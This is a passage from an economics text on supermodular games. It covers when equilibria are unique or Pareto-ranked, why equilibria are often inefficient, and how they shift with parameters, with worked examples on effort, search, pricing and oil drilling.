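A common test for uniqueness is the dominant-diagonal condition. It requires that if everyone raises their action by the same small amount, each player's own marginal payoff falls. For a player n with payoff uₙ and action xₙ, the sum of ∂²uₙ/∂xₙ∂xₘ over all players m, including n, must be negative. The term for m = n is the effect of the player's own action and the others are the complementarities. (The name refers to the table of these second derivatives, in which the own effects lie on the diagonal.)

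Milgrom and Roberts prove that a supermodular game with one-dimensional actions that meets this condition has only one equilibrium. Suppose there were several.

1. There would be a smallest equilibrium and a largest one. Let n be the player whose action rises most between them.
2. If everyone's action rose by as much as n's, the condition says that n's marginal payoff would fall. The others' actions rise by no more than n's, and under complementarity, smaller increases by the others help n's marginal payoff less. So it falls in any case, and is lower at the largest equilibrium than at the smallest.
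3. At the smallest equilibrium, n's marginal payoff can't be positive, since n has room to do more. At the largest, it can't be negative, since n has room to do less. So it can't have fallen, which contradicts step 2.

Milgrom and Roberts apply this to price competition with logit demand, where log profit is log(p − c) + log D. A firm's logit market share D depends only on the differences between prices, so it stays the same if all firms raise their prices equally. The slope of log D in the firm's own price is −λ(1 − D), so it stays the same too. The slope of log(p − c) is 1/(p − c), which falls as p rises. Marginal log profit therefore falls, and the condition holds at all prices above cost.

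The slope of a firm's best response equals its market share, D. We get this by putting the condition for the firm's best price, 1/(p − c) = λ(1 − D), into the formula for the slope. A firm with 30% of the market raises its price by about 0.30 when all its rivals raise theirs by 1. Since no firm has the whole market, the slope never reaches 1.

Since the game with logged profits has a unique equilibrium, it is dominance-solvable, meaning that repeatedly removing dominated actions leaves one price for each firm. The original game is also dominance-solvable, because taking logs preserves the order of profits. For example, suppose two firms with equally attractive products, no costs and λ = 1 can charge anything from 0 to 10. The best response to a price of 0 is about 1.28, and the best response to a price of 10 is about 8.05, so only prices between 1.28 and 8.05 survive the first round. After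 four rounds the range is 1.92 to 3.92, and further rounds shrink it toward the equilibrium price of 2.

Milgrom and Roberts reach the same conclusion for linear demand, for demand with a constant elasticity of substitution, and, under further parameter restrictions, for translog demand. Firms that sell several products each are harder to analyse, but Vives and Vravosinos report that the price equilibrium is still unique under logit demand. Nocke and Schutz (2018), in *Multiproduct-Firm Oligopoly*, prove that an equilibrium exists for a wider class of demand systems and give conditions under which it is unique.

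The dominant-diagonal condition is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary. In the effort game, the sum of second derivatives is 6m(1 − m) − 1, which is positive for m between 0.21 and 0.79. The condition therefore fails for every t, but the game with t = 0.1 has only one equilibrium. For symmetric games, Hefti's condition uses the slope of the best response only at the equilibria. If the best response crosses the diagonal only from above, there is exactly one symmetric equilibrium. If the game is also supermodular, there are no asymmetric equilibria either. To apply this condition we have to know something about the crossings, whereas we can check the dominant-diagonal condition without knowing where the equilibria are.

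When players affect only some of the others, the pattern of links also affects whether there is only one equilibrium. Private information can remove equilibria too, which Mathevet (2010), in *A contraction principle for finite global games*, attributes to weaker complementarities.

### What makes best responses steep?

The slope of a best response is −V₁₂/V₁₁, so it can be steep because others' actions strongly raise a player's marginal payoff or because that marginal payoff falls slowly as the player does more.

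**Increasing returns.** In one of Cooper and John's examples, a group's output rises faster than its total effort. Suppose output is S²/8, where S is total effort, and every member enjoys all of the output. Each member chooses an effort x between 0 and 1, which lowers their own payoff by x²/2. The marginal payoff of effort is then S/4 − x. If there are I members and the others each choose e, a member's best response is (I − 1)e/3, capped at 1.

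- With two or three members, the slope is below 1 and the only equilibrium is 0.
- With four, the slope is exactly 1, and every common effort from 0 to 1 is an equilibrium.
- With five or more, the slope is above 1 until the limit, and the equilibria are 0 and 1.

The technology is the same in all three cases, but in a larger group, more people's effort raises each member's return. If each extra unit of consumption is worth less than the last, as in Cooper and John's general model, the best response is flatter, so several equilibria are less likely.

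**Search.** Peter Diamond's 1982 model describes an economy in which people have to find someone to trade with. In Milgrom and Roberts's version, N traders each choose a search effort. A trader's chance of finding any particular partner is proportional to both traders' efforts, so a trader who chooses x gets αx times the total effort of the others, minus a cost C(x). Searching is useless if nobody else searches, so 0 is an equilibrium. If costs are smooth and convex, any common effort E is also an equilibrium when

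α(N − 1)E = C′(E).

The left side is the gain from a little more search and the right side is its cost. Suppose α = 0.06 and C(x) = 0.08x + x³/3, so that C′(E) = 0.08 + E². With eleven traders, the condition is 0.6E = 0.08 + E², which has solutions 0.2 and 0.4. Both are equilibria, as is 0. The slope of the best response is 1.5 at 0.2 and 0.75 at 0.4. With ten traders, the condition has no solution, and in the only equilibrium nobody searches.

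In Cooper and John's version of the model, each person decides once whether to produce a good, at a random cost between 0 and 1, and then meets one other person. If both have produced, they trade and each gets 1. Otherwise, any good produced is wasted. A person's strategy is a cutoff, the highest cost at which they will produce. If everyone else uses the cutoff e, a fraction G(e) of them produce, where G is the distribution of costs. Producing is then worth G(e) on average, so the best cutoff is G(e).

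Cutoffs of 0 and 1 are always equilibria, and the slope of the best response is the density of costs at the cutoff. If costs are spread evenly, G(e) = e and every cutoff is an equilibrium. If they are bunched around ½ with density 6c(1 − c), then G(e) = 3e² − 2e³, which is the best response in the effort game when t = 0. This curve is steep in the middle because many people have costs close to ½, so a small rise in the cutoff there brings in many new producers. Vives (2007), in *Games of Strategic Complementarities*, describes the same shape for technology adoption, where the benefit of adopting is an S-shaped function of how many others adopt.

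**Spending between sectors.** Cooper and John also describe an economy with two sectors, in which producers in each spend part of their income on the other's product. When one sector produces more, demand for the other's product rises. In their example, a sector's best response to the other's output Q is √(Q* × Q), where Q* is the positive equilibrium output. Producers spend only half their income on the other sector's product, so the slope of the best response at Q* is ½. The only other equilibrium is one in which both sectors shut down. If producers instead want only the other sector's product, the best response is proportional to Q. At one particular cost of production, the best response equals Q, so any common level of output is an equilibrium.

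In John Bryant's 1983 model, efforts are perfect complements, so output per person equals the smallest effort that anyone makes. Suppose each player's payoff is that smallest effort minus the square of their own. If the others all choose e, going above e lowers a player's payoff because it adds no output. Going slightly below e reduces output by one unit per unit of effort and the squared term by about 2e, which doesn't raise the payoff as long as e is at most ½. The best response is therefore to match the others up to ½, and every common effort from 0 to ½ is an equilibrium.

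The continuum of equilibria depends on efforts being perfect complements. If two players' output is instead the square root of the product of their efforts, each player's effort still makes the other's more productive, but more effort from one can partly make up for less from the other. The best response to effort e is the cube root of e/16, so the only equilibria are both players choosing 0 and both choosing ¼.

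### Yes-or-no choices

The one-for-one condition is much easier to meet when players have only two actions. Suppose a product sells at price p and is worth v + βs to each buyer, where s is the share of people who buy it and β is the strength of the network effect. If all buyers have the same v, nobody buying is an equilibrium when p is above v, and everybody buying is an equilibrium when p is below v + β. Both are equilibria at any price between v and v + β, even if β is tiny. This is because the best response jumps from not buying to buying at some value of s, and a jump is steeper than a one-for-one rise.

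Differences between buyers smooth out the jump. If v is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the share of people who want to buy is 1 − p + βs, as long as this is between 0 and 1. Its slope in s is β, so there is only one equilibrium if β is below 1. With β = 1.5 and a price of 1.2, there are three equilibria, in which 0%, 40% and 100% of people buy. Vives and Vravosinos describe a model by Masaki Aoyagi in which two firms compete for buyers who value a product more when their neighbours own it. In some equilibria of this model, one firm takes the whole market.

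Ball and Romer (1987), in *Sticky Prices As Coordination Failure*, use the same feature to explain why prices may not respond to a change in the money supply. Each producer must pay a small cost to change its price, such as the cost of printing a new menu. Without this cost, a producer's best price would rise by a fraction φ of any increase in the average price, where φ is between 0 and 1. Prices would still be complements, but because the slope φ is below 1, there would be only one equilibrium price.

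When changing a price is costly, a firm decides whether to change it at all. Suppose φ = 0.5, the money supply rises by 6%, and a change is worth the cost only if the old price is more than 4% too low.

- If nobody else changes their price, a producer's best price rises by 3%, so it isn't worth changing.
- If everyone else does, it rises by 6%, and the producer changes too.

Both outcomes are equilibria. With these numbers, the same is true for any increase in money between 4% and 8%. In general, the upper end of the range is 1/(1 − φ) times the lower end, so with φ = 0.9 the range would run from 4% to 40%.

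Ball and Romer then let the cost of changing prices differ across producers. The gain from adjusting still rises with the share of producers who adjust, but this no longer guarantees several equilibria. As with the buyers, the number of equilibria depends on how the costs are distributed. Two different shares can both be equilibria only if, somewhere between them, a rise of one percentage point in the share who adjust would lead at least another one per cent of producers to adjust.

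## When are some equilibria better for everyone?

In the effort game with t = 0, everyone choosing 0, everyone choosing ½ and everyone choosing 1 are all equilibria for any pure spillover b, but which of the three the players prefer depends on b.

The main result is Theorem 7 of Milgrom and Roberts, which applies when every player does at least as much in one equilibrium as in another. Every player is then at least as well off in the higher equilibrium if spillovers are positive, and in the lower one if they are negative. A supermodular game has a largest and a smallest equilibrium, so with positive spillovers the largest is best for every player and the smallest is worst. With negative spillovers the reverse holds. Equilibria are Pareto-ranked when they can be ordered so that no player prefers a lower-ranked one.

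### Why the ranking holds

Milgrom and Roberts omit the proof, calling it obvious. Let y and z be two equilibria, with y the higher one, and suppose spillovers are positive. Take any player.

1. In y, the player's action is a best response to the others' actions. Switching to their own action from z, while the others stay at y, therefore can't make the player better off.
2. If the others now also move down from y to z, the player can't gain from that either, because the spillover is positive.
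3. Everyone is now at z, and the player has not gained at any step. So y is at least as good for the player as z.

With negative spillovers, we start from z instead. The player can't gain by moving up to their action in y, or from the others then moving up too.

These steps apply whenever one equilibrium is higher than another, even without complementarity. But a game where best responses strictly fall as others do more has no such pair of equilibria.

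### Checking the spillover at one action

Complementarity also makes the condition easier to check. For the positive case, it is enough that others doing more doesn't harm a player who chooses their lowest action. By increasing differences, the gain from choosing a higher action x instead of the lowest one doesn't fall when the others do more. The payoff from x is this gain plus the payoff from the lowest action, so it doesn't fall either. For the negative case, it is enough that others doing more doesn't help a player who chooses their highest action, because that is the action at which a player gains most, or loses least, when the others do more.

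The lowest action often means taking no part, which makes the check trivial. In the messaging example, suppose a person who stays out gets 0 whatever the others do. The spillover at the lowest action is then zero, so all five people are at least as well off when everyone joins as in any other equilibrium, and no one is better off when nobody joins than in any other. The theorem doesn't rank the equilibrium where only Ann and Bo are members against the one where only Cal and Dee are, because neither is higher. Ann prefers the first and Cal the second.

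The search model works the same way. A trader who doesn't search gets 0 however hard the others search. With eleven traders and the numbers used earlier, the equilibrium efforts are 0, 0.2 and 0.4, and each trader's payoffs are 0, 0.005 and 0.043. In the model of adoption and search in Vives, a player's payoff is their own effort times a rising function of the average effort, minus a cost, so a player who makes no effort again gets no spillover.

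The joint task fails both checks, because Column's switch to high harms Row if Row plays low and helps Row if Row plays high. Both players prefer the high equilibrium, but we can't infer this from the signs of the spillovers. If we swapped the payoffs 0.4 and 0.6, all the signs would stay the same, but both players would prefer the low equilibrium.

### Payoffs in the effort game

In the effort game, the whole spillover is 6xm(1 − m) + b, which equals b at the lowest effort and is at most 1.5 + b at the highest. So by the theorem, higher equilibria are better when b is at least 0, and lower ones are better when b is at most −1.5.

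When t = 0, a player's payoff is 0 if everyone chooses 0, 1/8 + b/2 if everyone chooses ½, and 1/2 + b if everyone chooses 1.

| Pure spillover b | Everyone at 0 | Everyone at ½ | Everyone at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.625 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.125 | 0 |
| −2 | 0 | −0.875 | −1.5 |

The top equilibrium is best when b = 1 and the bottom one is best when b = −2, even though players behave identically in both games. When b = −0.5, the top and bottom equilibria give the same payoff and the middle one is worst. The theorem doesn't apply in that case because the spillover is negative at low efforts and positive at some high ones.

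The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The payoffs above rise with effort when b is above −0.25 and fall with effort when b is below −0.75.

The proof of Cooper and John's Proposition 4 explains why the middle equilibrium can be the worst. They compare symmetric equilibria when payoffs are smooth and spillovers are positive everywhere, by following a player who best responds while all the others gradually raise their action. At a best response, a small change in the player's own action has no first-order effect on their payoff, so the payoff changes only because of the spillover. The payoff difference between two symmetric equilibria is therefore the total of the spillovers along the way from one to the other. In the effort game with b = −0.5, this total is −1/8 from 0 to ½ and +1/8 from ½ to 1.

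Cooper and John's Proposition 5 applies the same reasoning when the best response is to match the others' action over a whole range, so that every common action in the range is an equilibrium. With positive spillovers, payoffs rise with the common action throughout the range. In Bryant's model, every common effort e from 0 to ½ is an equilibrium, and the payoff e − e² rises from 0 to ¼ as e increases.

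### Why even the best equilibrium is usually inefficient

An outcome is efficient, or Pareto optimal, if no other outcome is better for some player and worse for none. Theorem 7 compares equilibria only with one another. *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* (2026) uses it in a model where agents collect data at a cost and exchange it, and shows that every agent weakly prefers the largest equilibrium to all the others. This is stronger than being efficient among the equilibria, because no agent prefers a different one. But the largest equilibrium may still be inefficient, because an outcome that is not an equilibrium may be better for all the agents.

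Cooper and John's Proposition 2 shows that at a symmetric equilibrium strictly inside the range of actions, some small joint move makes everyone better off whenever V₂ isn't zero. A player's marginal payoff V₁ is zero at such an equilibrium. If spillovers are positive and everyone raises their action by a small amount d, each player loses an amount proportional to d² from their own change and gains about V₂ × d from the others' changes. The gain is larger when d is small. If spillovers are negative, everyone gains by lowering their actions instead. Proposition 3 adds that with positive spillovers there is a higher common action that the players would choose if they could decide together.

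When t = 0.1, b = 0 and the term 3m² − 2m³ is multiplied by 0.8, the effort game has equilibria at 0.146, 0.5 and 0.854, with payoffs of 0.011, 0.125 and 0.364. Starting from the best equilibrium, a player who alone works 0.01 harder loses 0.00005. If everyone works 0.01 harder, each gains about 0.005, roughly 100 times that loss. The best common effort is about 0.98, which gives each player a payoff of 0.401.

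The gap can be much larger. In the search model with eleven traders, the best equilibrium has an effort of 0.4 and gives each trader a payoff of 0.043. If they could all agree to search at 1.13, each would get about 0.195. Vives and Vravosinos cite a similar finding by Rota-Graziosi that governments competing through tax rates can all gain by coordinating them if a higher tax in one country benefits the others.

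Dubey (1983), in *Inefficiency of Nash Equilibria*, proves a general version that does not require symmetry, complementarity or spillovers of one sign. For almost all games with smooth payoffs, an equilibrium can be efficient only if at least one player's action is at a corner of their action set, such as 0 or 1 in the effort game. To see why, suppose there are two players who each choose a number, with spillovers s₁ on player 1 and s₂ on player 2. At an equilibrium inside the range, a small change in both actions alters player 1's payoff by s₁ times player 2's change, and player 2's payoff by s₂ times player 1's change. Unless one of the spillovers is exactly zero, we can choose the direction of each change so that both players gain.

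In Dubey's example, each player wants the pair of actions to be close to a favourite point. Suppose player 1's favourite is (0.2, 0.8) and player 2's is (0.6, 0.4), and each player's payoff is minus the squared distance. Player 1 controls only the first number and picks 0.2, and player 2 controls only the second and picks 0.4. At (0.2, 0.4) each player gets −0.16, while at (0.4, 0.6) each would get −0.08.

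Efficient equilibria exist where these arguments fail. In the effort game with t = 0 and b at least 0, each player gets the highest possible payoff when everyone chooses the maximum effort of 1. In Cooper and John's trading model, the equilibrium where everybody produces is efficient because the spillover shrinks to zero there. Bryant's model has an efficient equilibrium at an effort of ½, inside the range of possible efforts, but its payoffs have a kink. Output depends on the smallest effort, so a player who stays at ½ gains nothing when the others work harder.

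An equilibrium at a corner can be inefficient. In the effort game with t = 0.1 and b = −1, the only equilibrium has everyone choosing effort 1. Each player then gets −0.4, but would get 0 if nobody made any effort. In the arms race, countries with equal stocks have no lead over each other, so both would also be better off with equal but smaller stocks, which cost less.

### When players want different equilibria

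Spillovers can help some players and harm others. Suppose that in the effort game with t = 0, some workshop members benefit from the shared reputation (b = 1) and others are harmed by the noise (b = −2). All members still behave alike, and the equilibria are still 0, ½ and 1. But as effort goes from 0 to 1, the first group's payoffs rise from 0 to 1.5 and the second group's fall from 0 to −1.5.

Theorem 7 covers the case where the positive condition holds for one group of players and the negative condition for everyone else. The largest equilibrium is then the best one for the first group and the worst one for the rest, and the smallest equilibrium is the reverse. Milgrom and Roberts give the example of a new technology that becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. People poorly served by the old technology prefer the equilibrium with the most adoption, and people well served by it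 like that equilibrium least.

The oil-drilling game is a conflict between two firms in identical positions. A firm that waits does best when its rival drills, because it can then see whether there is oil. The table shows the expected payoffs worked out in the first section, with firm 1's listed first.

| | Firm 2 drills | Firm 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 drills | 1, 1 | 1, 2.7 |
| Firm 1 waits | 2.7, 1 | 0, 0 |

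In each of the two equilibria, one firm drills and the other waits. The actions become complements if we treat waiting as firm 1's higher action and drilling as firm 2's. The largest equilibrium is then the one where firm 1 waits and firm 2 drills.

The conditions of Theorem 7 hold here. Firm 1's lowest action is drilling, which pays it 1 whatever firm 2 does. Firm 2's highest action is also drilling, which pays it 1 whatever firm 1 does. So the largest equilibrium must be the best for firm 1 and the worst for firm 2. In that equilibrium firm 1 waits and gets 2.7 while firm 2 drills and gets 1, so each firm would rather be the one that waits.

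There is also a mixed equilibrium, where each firm drills with probability 1/2.7, or about 37%. Both firms drill about 14% of the time, and both wait about 40% of the time. Each firm expects a payoff of 1, so neither would be worse off in either of the other two equilibria.

In the original model, from Hendricks and Kovenock's *Asymmetric information, information externalities, and efficiency* (1989), each firm has a private geological report and two periods in which to drill before its lease expires. A firm drills early if its report is good enough, and it requires a better report when its rival is more likely to drill. There is always an equilibrium in which both firms use the same standard. There can also be two others, in which one firm either drills in the first period or gives up its lease, while the other always waits to see what happens.

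When both firms use the same standard, they can drill too much or too little. If both have good reports, they may drill at the same time, although one well would have shown whether the second was worth drilling. If both wait, each firm infers that the other's report was not very good. Both may then abandon their leases even when the two reports together would justify drilling.

Hendricks and Kovenock compare these predictions with data on 1,056 offshore tracts in the United States. Firms had five years to drill. They drilled 234 tracts in the first year, 138 in the second, and about 100 in each of the remaining three. If firms had agreed on who should go first, most of the drilling should have come early, so Hendricks and Kovenock conclude that firms generally fail to coordinate. Firms with only one or two leases show much the same pattern, which suggests that the delay isn't simply due to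 firms with many leases drilling them one after another. Hendricks and Porter model the delay as a war of attrition, a game in which each side hopes to outlast the other, and note that no firm gains from waiting if they all wait.

Bargaining does not always solve the problem, even though each firm in the table would pay up to 1.7 to be the one that waits. Hendricks and Kovenock study a case where one firm has the right to go second and can offer to buy the other's lease. The would-be buyer has a reason to hide its own report, because a good report would raise the price of the lease. The other firm, not knowing the report, sometimes drills when neither should.

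More recent evidence suggests that the losses are large. *Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry* (Hodgson, 2024) estimates a model of drilling in the North Sea between 1964 and 1990, in which a firm has a 64% chance of learning the result of a rival's well. In simulations where firms have no incentive to wait for each other's results, exploration happens about a year and a half earlier and the industry's surplus is 52% higher. If firms instead see every result but their incentive to wait is unchanged, the surplus rises by 24%, because they waste fewer wells. So the spillover itself is valuable, and much of the loss comes from the delay it encourages.

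### Outsiders, and which equilibrium occurs

Theorem 7 ranks equilibria only for the players. In price competition between similar products, all the firms prefer the equilibrium with the highest prices, but their customers don't. Take the two firms from the first section, each of which earns p(20 − p + 0.8r) when it charges p and its rival charges r, and suppose prices must be whole numbers. There are then two equilibria. If both firms charge 16, each earns 268.8, and if both charge 17, each earns 282.2. Moving from 16 to 17 raises the firms' combined profit by about 27. Their customers lose about 33, since they pay 1 more on each of roughly 33 units, so the equilibrium that is better for both firms is worse overall.

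Efficiency also depends on whose payoffs we count. Both firms would earn 500 if they charged 50 each, and every equilibrium price is too low for them. A competition authority that counts buyers as well would disagree.

In other games, outsiders prefer the same equilibria as the players. Cooper and John's model of an economy with two sectors includes people who produce nothing and spend what they already own. When the sectors produce more, prices fall, and these people benefit along with the producers.

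The ranking alone also isn't enough to predict which equilibrium will occur. Cooper and John call it a coordination failure when an economy is in an equilibrium that everyone likes less than another one.

Even players with identical payoffs can get stuck in an equilibrium that is worse for all of them. In another of Milgrom and Roberts's examples, a team of managers runs a firm, and each manager's payoff is the firm's whole profit. The most profitable plan is always an equilibrium, since no manager can raise profit by departing from it. Suppose one manager decides whether to buy flexible machines and another decides whether to widen the product range. Profit is 3 if both make the change, −1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. If both start with the old methods and each responds to the other's last choice, neither will ever change.

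## How do equilibria move when conditions change?

The two managers in the last example keep the old methods only as long as each change loses money on its own. If flexible machines became cheap enough to be profitable on their own, the first manager would buy them whatever the second did. The second would then widen the product range, so the old methods would no longer be an equilibrium. Comparative statics is the study of how choices or equilibria change with a parameter, such as the price of a machine. With complementarity, we can often tell the direction of the change without solving for any equilibrium. Economists call such results monotone comparative statics.

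### The largest and smallest equilibria rise

Theorem 6 of Milgrom and Roberts applies to supermodular games in which each player's payoff has increasing differences in the player's own action and a parameter t, meaning that a rise in t never reduces the gain from moving to a higher action. In such games, the largest and smallest equilibria never fall when t rises.

The proof combines Topkis's theorem for a single decision with Tarski's way of finding the largest fixed point. Let f(x, t) give each player's largest best response to the actions x when the parameter is t.

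1. By Topkis's theorem, f(x, t) doesn't fall when t rises and x stays the same.
2. The largest equilibrium at t is the least upper bound of all x for which f(x, t) ≥ x.
3. If t rises to t′, any x with f(x, t) ≥ x also has f(x, t′) ≥ f(x, t) ≥ x. No x drops out of the set, so its least upper bound can't fall.

The smallest equilibrium is the greatest lower bound of the set of x at which the smallest best responses are no higher than x. This set can only lose members when t rises, so the smallest equilibrium can't fall. The largest and smallest equilibria also bound play in mixed and correlated equilibria, as well as rationalizable play, so those bounds can't fall either.

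The effort game meets the condition because the cross-derivative of the payoff in effort and t is 1. A change that affects only one player also meets it, because it leaves everyone else's gains unchanged.

If a game has only one equilibrium, the theorem gives the direction it moves. Take two firms with equally attractive products, logit demand, λ = 1 and unit cost c. Log profit has increasing differences in a firm's price and c, so a higher cost can't lower the equilibrium price. Here we can also solve for the price, which is c + 2.

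### What the theorem leaves out

When a game has several equilibria, those between the lowest and the highest can rise or fall as conditions change. The table gives two examples. In one, the private benefit t in the effort game rises from 0 to 0.05. The other is Yildiz's version of the search model, where a player who makes effort x finds a partner with probability x × g(m), and a match is worth θ. If g(m) = 3m² − 2m³, this is the effort game with no private benefit, and θ is the strength of the complementarity.

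| Change | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort game, t from 0 to 0.05 | 0 to 0.0606 | 0.5 to 0.395 | 1 to 1 |
| Search, θ from 0.9 to 1 | 0 to 0 | 0.667 to 0.5 | 0.833 to 1 |

The middle equilibrium falls in both cases, so in the search model people at that equilibrium would search less when a match is worth more. The table also shows that an extremal equilibrium may not move. If nobody searches, a more valuable match doesn't make searching worthwhile, so the smallest equilibrium stays at 0.

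The theorem doesn't give the size of a change or its effect on payoffs. In the effort game with b = −2, raising t from 0 to 0.05 lowers each player's payoff at the smallest equilibrium from 0 to about −0.12, because the others' extra effort harms each player. With b = 0, that payoff rises slightly, to 0.002.

The theorem also doesn't rule out a switch from one equilibrium to another. If many workshops play the effort game and some move from the largest equilibrium to the smallest, average effort can fall even though t has risen, so a researcher who doesn't know which equilibrium each workshop is in can't rely on the average. Echenique and Komunjer (2009), in *Testing Models With Multiple Equilibria by Quantile Methods*, derive predictions for the small and large quantiles of an outcome, the values near the bottom and top of its distribution. These predictions hold even with several equilibria,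 so researchers can use them to test for complementarity.

### Why equilibria that move the wrong way are unstable

Suppose everyone in the effort game chooses 0.5, which is an equilibrium at t = 0, and t then rises to 0.05. The middle equilibrium falls to 0.395, but the players move away from it. The best response to 0.5 is now 0.55, and if everyone keeps responding to the previous round's efforts, they rise to 0.55, 0.625, 0.733, 0.874 and then 1.

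The same thing happens from any equilibrium in a supermodular game. Suppose for simplicity that best responses are unique. When t rises, each player's best response to the old equilibrium actions is at least as high as before. Actions then never fall from one round to the next, so the process leads to an equilibrium at least as high as the old one. Vives and Vravosinos note that this also holds for other kinds of learning, including fictitious play.

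In *Comparative Statics by Adaptive Dynamics and The Correspondence Principle* (2000, journal version 2002), Echenique uses this to show that if a rule selects one equilibrium for each value of t, and the selected equilibrium changes continuously with t but doesn't always rise with it, the rule must select unstable equilibria at some values of t.

We can see why from the middle equilibrium of the effort game, which falls from 0.4 at t = 0.048 to about 0.395 at t = 0.05. If t is 0.05 and everyone starts at 0.4, the best response is 0.402, so the players move away from 0.395 even though they started close to it. A selection that falls as t rises always has this problem, because the equilibrium it selects at a slightly lower t is slightly higher than the one at the current t, and players who start there don't come down.

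This argument requires a continuous selection. If a rule selects 1 when t is below 0.05 and the smallest equilibrium otherwise, the selected equilibrium falls from 1 to 0.0606 at t = 0.05, even though both equilibria are stable.

Paul Samuelson introduced the idea of linking stability to comparative statics in 1941 and called it the correspondence principle. According to Honkapohja (2003), it became a standard tool of economics in the 1950s and 1960s. In the effort game it follows from a short calculation. Let ρ be the slope of the best response at a symmetric equilibrium, and suppose t rises by a small amount d. If the equilibrium effort changes by c, each player's best response changes by d directly and by ρc because the others have changed their effort. So

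c = d + ρc, which gives c = d/(1 − ρ).

Equilibrium effort therefore rises with t if ρ is below 1 and falls if ρ is above 1. The slope ρ also determines stability. If everyone starts slightly away from the equilibrium, each round of best responses multiplies the distance by about ρ, so the players return if ρ is below 1 and move further away if it is above 1. At the middle equilibrium with t = 0, the slope is 1.5, so a small rise in t lowers equilibrium effort by twice the rise in t.

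As McLennan points out, economists usually disregard unstable equilibria, which often leaves only those that move in the expected direction. Echenique's result extends the principle to many players, actions with several parts, and many kinds of learning.

The converse, that an equilibrium which rises with t is stable, needs further conditions. Suppose a firm has two separate workshops, one in equilibrium at an effort of 0 and the other at ½. If t rises only in the first workshop, its effort rises and the second stays at ½. The firm has moved to a higher equilibrium, but that equilibrium is unstable because the second workshop's is. *A weak correspondence principle for models with complementarities* (Echenique, 2004) proves that selections of equilibria that rise with t pick stable ones under additional regularity conditions.

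### The multiplier

When ρ is between 0 and 1, the factor 1/(1 − ρ) is greater than 1, and economists call it the multiplier. At the smallest equilibrium of the effort game with t = 0.05, the slope ρ is 6 × 0.0606 × 0.9394, or about 0.34, so the multiplier is about 1.5. If t rises by 0.001, each player first raises their effort by 0.001. Each then responds to the others' increases by adding another 0.00034, then 0.00012, and so on. In total, each player's effort rises by about 0.0015.

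| Private benefit t | Smallest equilibrium | Slope ρ | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.061 | 0.34 | 1.5 |
| 0.09 | 0.153 | 0.78 | 4.5 |
| 0.096 | 0.2 | 0.96 | 25 |

The multiplier is accurate only for small changes, because it varies as the equilibrium moves. Between t = 0 and t = 0.05, effort rises by 0.0606, which is about 1.2 times the rise in t.

If the parameter doesn't simply add to the best response, the change in equilibrium is the parameter's direct effect on the best response times 1/(1 − ρ). In the search example, when θ rises from 0.9 to 1, a player at the largest equilibrium would raise their effort from 0.833 to 0.926 if the others didn't change theirs. In equilibrium, everyone's effort rises to 1.

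### How a shock to one player spreads

Cooper and John analyse what happens when conditions change for only one of I identical players. If ρ is a player's response when all the others raise their actions by one unit, then s = ρ/(I − 1) is the response when only one of them does. Suppose the shock would raise the first player's action by d if nobody else moved. Let x be the first player's final change and y the change of each other player. Then

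- x = d + ρy
- y = sx + (ρ − s)y.

The term (ρ − s)y is each other player's response to the remaining I − 2 players. Solving the two equations gives

- x = d(1 − ρ + s) / ((1 + s)(1 − ρ))
- y = ds / ((1 + s)(1 − ρ))

and adding up all the players' changes gives a total of d/(1 − ρ).

Suppose Ann and four others are at the smallest equilibrium of the effort game with t = 0.05, and Ann's private benefit rises by 0.01.

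| Change in effort | Ann | Each of the others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the others respond | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.0100 |
| After everyone has adjusted | 0.0104 | 0.0012 | 0.0152 |

Ann's extra effort raises the average that each colleague faces, so they work harder too, which gives everyone a reason to do a little more. Most of the additional effort comes from people whose private benefit hasn't changed.

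Cooper and John say that a shock to one player has multiplier effects when the total response of all players exceeds that player's final response, which in turn exceeds the direct effect, meaning the player's response if nobody else moved. Their Proposition 6 shows that a stable equilibrium has multiplier effects if and only if there is strategic complementarity. With strategic substitutes, the other players move in the opposite direction, so the total response is smaller than the direct effect.

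The effects are larger in the pricing example. At the equilibrium price of c + 2, each firm's best response has a slope of ½. If one firm's unit cost rises by 0.03 and its rival's price stays fixed, the firm raises its price by half as much, 0.015. In equilibrium it raises its price by 0.02, and the rival raises its price by 0.01 even though its own costs haven't changed. If both firms' costs rise by 0.03, both prices rise by the full 0.03.

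The multiplier builds up over several rounds, so the first response to a change is smaller than the eventual one. Adjustment costs can have a similar effect on a single decision-maker. *Comparative Statics with Adjustment Costs and the Le Chatelier Principle* (2025) proves that if changing an action is costly in the short run, the long-run response to a shock is larger than the short-run response. The result requires the payoff to satisfy the usual ordinal conditions for complementarity, but the costs need only meet a mild monotonicity condition.

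### Jumps and persistence

In the effort game, the multiplier at the smallest equilibrium grows without limit as t approaches √3/18, or about 0.096. Above that value, only the equilibrium at 1 remains. Suppose t rises slowly from 0 to 0.1 and then falls back, and the players have time to settle after each change.

| Private benefit t | 0 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
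| Effort | 0 | 0.061 | 0.153 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When t is 0.05, the players choose an effort of 0.061 if t is rising and 1 if it is falling. Effort stays at 1 when t returns to 0 because 1 is still a stable equilibrium. The benefit that started the jump is gone, but each player now has a reason to work hard because the others do.

A temporary policy can have a permanent effect. Suppose the government pays a subsidy of t per unit of effort and the players start at 0. Effort continues to 1 if it is above ½ when the subsidy ends, and falls back to 0 if it is below ½. A subsidy of 0.09 has no lasting effect, however long it runs, because effort rises only to 0.153.

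A larger subsidy has a lasting effect only if it continues until effort passes ½. With t = 0.1, effort rises slowly, because the best response is only just above the others' effort when they choose about 0.2. If players respond to the previous round, effort first passes ½ in round 35. A government that stopped paying after 34 rounds, when effort was 0.49, would achieve nothing permanent. Effort passes ½ in round 7 with t = 0.15 and in round 4 with t = 0.2. These two subsidies cost more per round but can end much sooner.

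Undoing the change takes a tax on effort, so we extend the game to allow negative t. The high equilibrium falls from 1 to 0.8 as the tax rises from 0 to 0.096. At any higher tax, this equilibrium disappears and play moves to 0. For any t between −0.096 and 0.096, the players' effort depends on what happened before as well as on t.

Whether a permanent change is desirable depends on the pure spillover b. The temporary subsidy permanently changes each player's payoff from 0 to 1.5 if b = 1, but from 0 to −1.5 if b = −2.

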